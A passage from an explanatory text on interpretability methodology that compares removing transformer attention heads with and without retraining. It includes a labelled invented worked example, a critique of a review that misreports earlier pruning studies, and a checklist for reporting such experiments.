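Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) give a good example of this design in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* They trained a model with 124 million weights on about 1.2 billion tokens, replaced the attention weights in a quarter of its heads with fixed averages over sample texts, and trained it on as many tokens again. The altered heads still moved information, but where they read from no longer depended on the input. The control started from the same weights and was trained on the same data in the same order, but kept ordinary attention. The altered model's final perplexity was 0.77% higher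 than the control's. Fixing the same number of randomly chosen heads in each layer instead nearly doubled this gap.

They also found that the result depends on how one defines an equal budget. With equal numbers of tokens, fixing a head's attention gave lower perplexity than pruning the same head. With equal computing time, pruning gave lower perplexity because the pruned model ran faster and got through more data. Researchers should therefore specify whether they matched tokens or computing time.

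The best method for choosing heads can also change after further training. Li and colleagues found that a score based on the residual stream better predicted the immediate harm from replacing one head, but choosing heads whose attention varied little gave lower perplexity after further training. *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025) found a similar reversal in an image classifier. Before fine-tuning, accuracy fell more slowly when heads were chosen by circuit analysis than by a gradient-based score, but after fine-tuning, the gradient-based choice preserved accuracy best. A study that reports results from only one stage can't support claims about the other.

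The researcher should report a recovery curve rather than a single final score, testing the pruned model and the tuned unpruned control at, say, 0, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 training steps. The curve shows whether the gap between them was still closing when training stopped. A copy with the same number of randomly chosen heads removed should get the same training, for a reason shown by the numbers below.

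Finally, the researcher analyses the retrained model as if it were a new one, recording again what each remaining head attends to and writes, and repeating the removals. The list of surviving heads can't replace this analysis, because several lists may do about equally well. Livertovsky, Somin and Singer (2026), in *Complementary Attention Head Pruning for Efficient Transformers*, grouped BERT's heads by their attention patterns, kept one from each group and then fine-tuned the model. They compared the result with a method that trains gates and weights together. When both methods kept 69 of the 144 heads, they shared 36 in a typical run, while two random choices of 69 would share about 33. At that size, the two methods averaged 52.7% and 51.0% accuracy on a test with five grades of sentiment. With 26 heads left, they shared 11, against about 5 expected by chance.

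### The invented example in numbers

Suppose the study of H gives these results on 10,000 sentences where the model chooses between a singular and a plural verb. All the figures are invented.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full model | 90.0% |
| Without H | 89.7% |
| Without H and its backups | 71.0% |
| Without as many random heads | 88.5% |
| Without H and its backups, after fine-tuning | 88.9% |
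| Full model after the same fine-tuning (control) | 90.4% |

Removing H lowers accuracy by 0.3 points, or 30 sentences. Whether that is noise depends on how many answers changed. If 65 went from right to wrong and 35 from wrong to right, the net loss of 30 is three times the standard deviation expected by chance (√100 = 10). If 1,000 answers changed and the net loss was still 30, it would be less than one standard deviation (about 32). Either way, the comparison supports only the conclusion that accuracy on these sentences hardly depends on H when the other heads' outputs can change in response to its removal. It doesn't show that H does nothing, or even that H isn't the head that normally carries the subject's number.

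Removing the backups as well lowers accuracy by another 18.7 points, so the model relies on them when H is gone. The table doesn't show whether H and the backups share a job, because it lacks the accuracy with H in place and the backups removed. If that accuracy were 89.0%, H could make up for the missing backups, and the two would be substitutes. If it were 71.3%, H would contribute almost nothing, and the heads labelled "backups" would have been doing the job all along.

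Removing the random heads lowers accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 19.0 for H and its backups. If other random draws give similar results, removing H and its backups does much more damage than removing that many heads usually does. The comparison doesn't show what each head computes, or that the damage is specific to agreement, which would require testing the sentences with "fell". The group also isn't the model's only means of agreement, since the model still scores 71.0% without it and guessing would give 50%.

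Fine-tuning brings accuracy from 71.0% back to 88.9%, so the remaining weights can learn most of the lost ability with this budget and these data. The original model still lost 19 points before retraining. The recovery doesn't show which heads took over, or whether they relearned agreement or reconnected something that was still there.

The loss with retraining is the gap to the control, 90.4 − 88.9 = 1.5 points. Measuring against the original 90.0% would give only 1.1 points, because it would leave out the full model's own gain from more training. The 1.5 points can't be attributed to losing what H and its backups did, because any model with that many fewer heads may end up slightly worse. The copy with random heads removed therefore needs fine-tuning too. If it also reached 88.9%, the 1.5 points would be due to the model's smaller size. If it reached 90.3%, most of the loss would be due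 to the particular heads removed.

Reporting only 90.0% and 88.9% would make the group look dispensable, while reporting only 90.0% and 71.0% would make it look essential, though both sets of figures would be correct. Comparing the 88.9% with the 88.5% for random heads would be even more misleading, because only one of those models had further training.

### Published claims that mix up the two methods

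The January 2026 review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, by Kadem and Zheng, is a useful example because its errors are easy to check. The table compares its account of the two 2019 experiments with the original papers.

| Kadem and Zheng | Original paper |
|---|---|
| Michel and colleagues: 70–90% of BERT's heads are removable with minimal loss | About 40% on MultiNLI, 50% on two other tasks and 60% on a sentiment task |
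| Voita and colleagues removed each of 48 heads in turn: 17 caused large drops, 13 moderate and 18 minimal | No single-head removals. Gates and encoder weights trained together |
| Voita and colleagues removed 79% of the model within 0.15 BLEU | 38 of 48 encoder heads (79%), which is 26% of the model's 144 heads |
| Voita and colleagues kept 92% of performance with 17% of heads | 98% of the BLEU score with 18% of heads |
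| Voita and colleagues found positional heads among the least important | Largely among the most relevant, and among the last to go |

Michel and colleagues write in their introduction that "the majority of heads must remain" to avoid catastrophic drops. Of BERT's 144 heads, 40% is about 58, while 70–90% would be 101 to 130. The 70–90% range might come from studies with retraining, or from studies that removed one head at a time, since most heads can be removed individually. The 17 in the second row may be a misreading of Voita and colleagues' result for an encoder with 17 heads left, where they reported that every role survived.

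The claim about 79% of the model is even further off when measured by weights. Going by the translation model's published dimensions, the 38 pruned heads hold less than a tenth of its weights, because pruning left the decoder, the feed-forward blocks and the word vectors in place.

These errors change what we can conclude from the experiments. Kadem and Zheng conclude that redundancy makes models robust, meaning they keep working when individual parts fail. Only pruning without retraining can test this, because a model can't be retrained at the moment a part fails in use. Voita and colleagues retrained their model, so their result is not evidence of robustness. Michel and colleagues' result supports robustness only up to the removal of 20% of heads in the translation model and 40–60% in BERT.

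Kadem and Zheng also take the 79% as proof that removing parts is enough to compress a model, but it doesn't show that, because Voita and colleagues trained the encoder throughout the pruning. Switching off the same 38 heads in the original model without retraining should not be expected to keep it within 0.15 BLEU.

The review also wrongly credits Voita and colleagues with finding backup heads that become active only under ablation. They reported that functions moved to other heads as the weights changed. The study of indirect object identification in GPT-2 small found the backup heads, and it kept the model's weights fixed. Confusing the two findings obscures the distinction between self-repair and spare capacity. An earlier section of the review describes Voita and colleagues' masks as learned during training, so the review gives two incompatible accounts of one experiment.

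Part of the confusion may go back to 2019, when Michel and colleagues described the other team's method as gradient descent on the mask variables, without mentioning that it also trained the encoder's weights. A reader who knew the method only from that description would take it for pruning without retraining.

Recent papers on pruning make smaller versions of the mistake. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro cite both 2019 papers for the finding that many heads can be zeroed at inference time (when the finished model is in use) without hurting performance. That describes Michel and colleagues' experiment but not Voita and colleagues'. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro's own results don't depend on the citation, because they kept the weights frozen and measured the effect themselves.

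Livertovsky and colleagues cite Michel and colleagues as finding that one head per layer is often enough. But Michel and colleagues reduced one layer at a time, leaving the others intact, and they state that neither of their models could be cut to one head in every layer without retraining or a substantial loss in performance.

Livertovsky and colleagues also conclude that most heads in pre-trained transformers are redundant. On the sentiment test, BERT-large scored 56.8% with all its heads and 53.3% with about 15% of them. But the pruned model had three more epochs of fine-tuning, and the paper doesn't describe an unpruned model with the same extra training. Two of the competing methods had no fine-tuning after pruning and fell to about 31% with the same number of heads. The large gap between them and the new method therefore combines the effect of the choice of heads with the effect of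 the extra training, which Livertovsky and colleagues partly acknowledge. The results support the claim that BERT can learn this task with few heads, but not the claim that the other heads were redundant before the extra training.

Li and colleagues get it right. They credit Michel and colleagues with the gradient score, define it as the average absolute gradient with respect to a gate on the head's output, and say they use it to prune once and then continue training. They base their claims about the effect of training on their own control.

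### What a report must state

A reader can check a conclusion about a head if the report gives:

- the claim, and whether it concerns the original model or the retrained one
- which heads were removed, how the researchers chose them, and on which data
- the test data, including text that doesn't need the function, with the number of examples
- every replacement value, with the result for each
- the scores without the head, without its backups and without both, and how the researchers searched for backups
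- the random controls, with the number of draws and what they were matched on
- for retraining, which weights were trained, on what data, for how many steps and with what learning-rate schedule
- the scores straight after removal and along the recovery curve, beside those of the tuned unpruned control
- what the remaining heads attend to and write after retraining, if the report makes any claim about their roles
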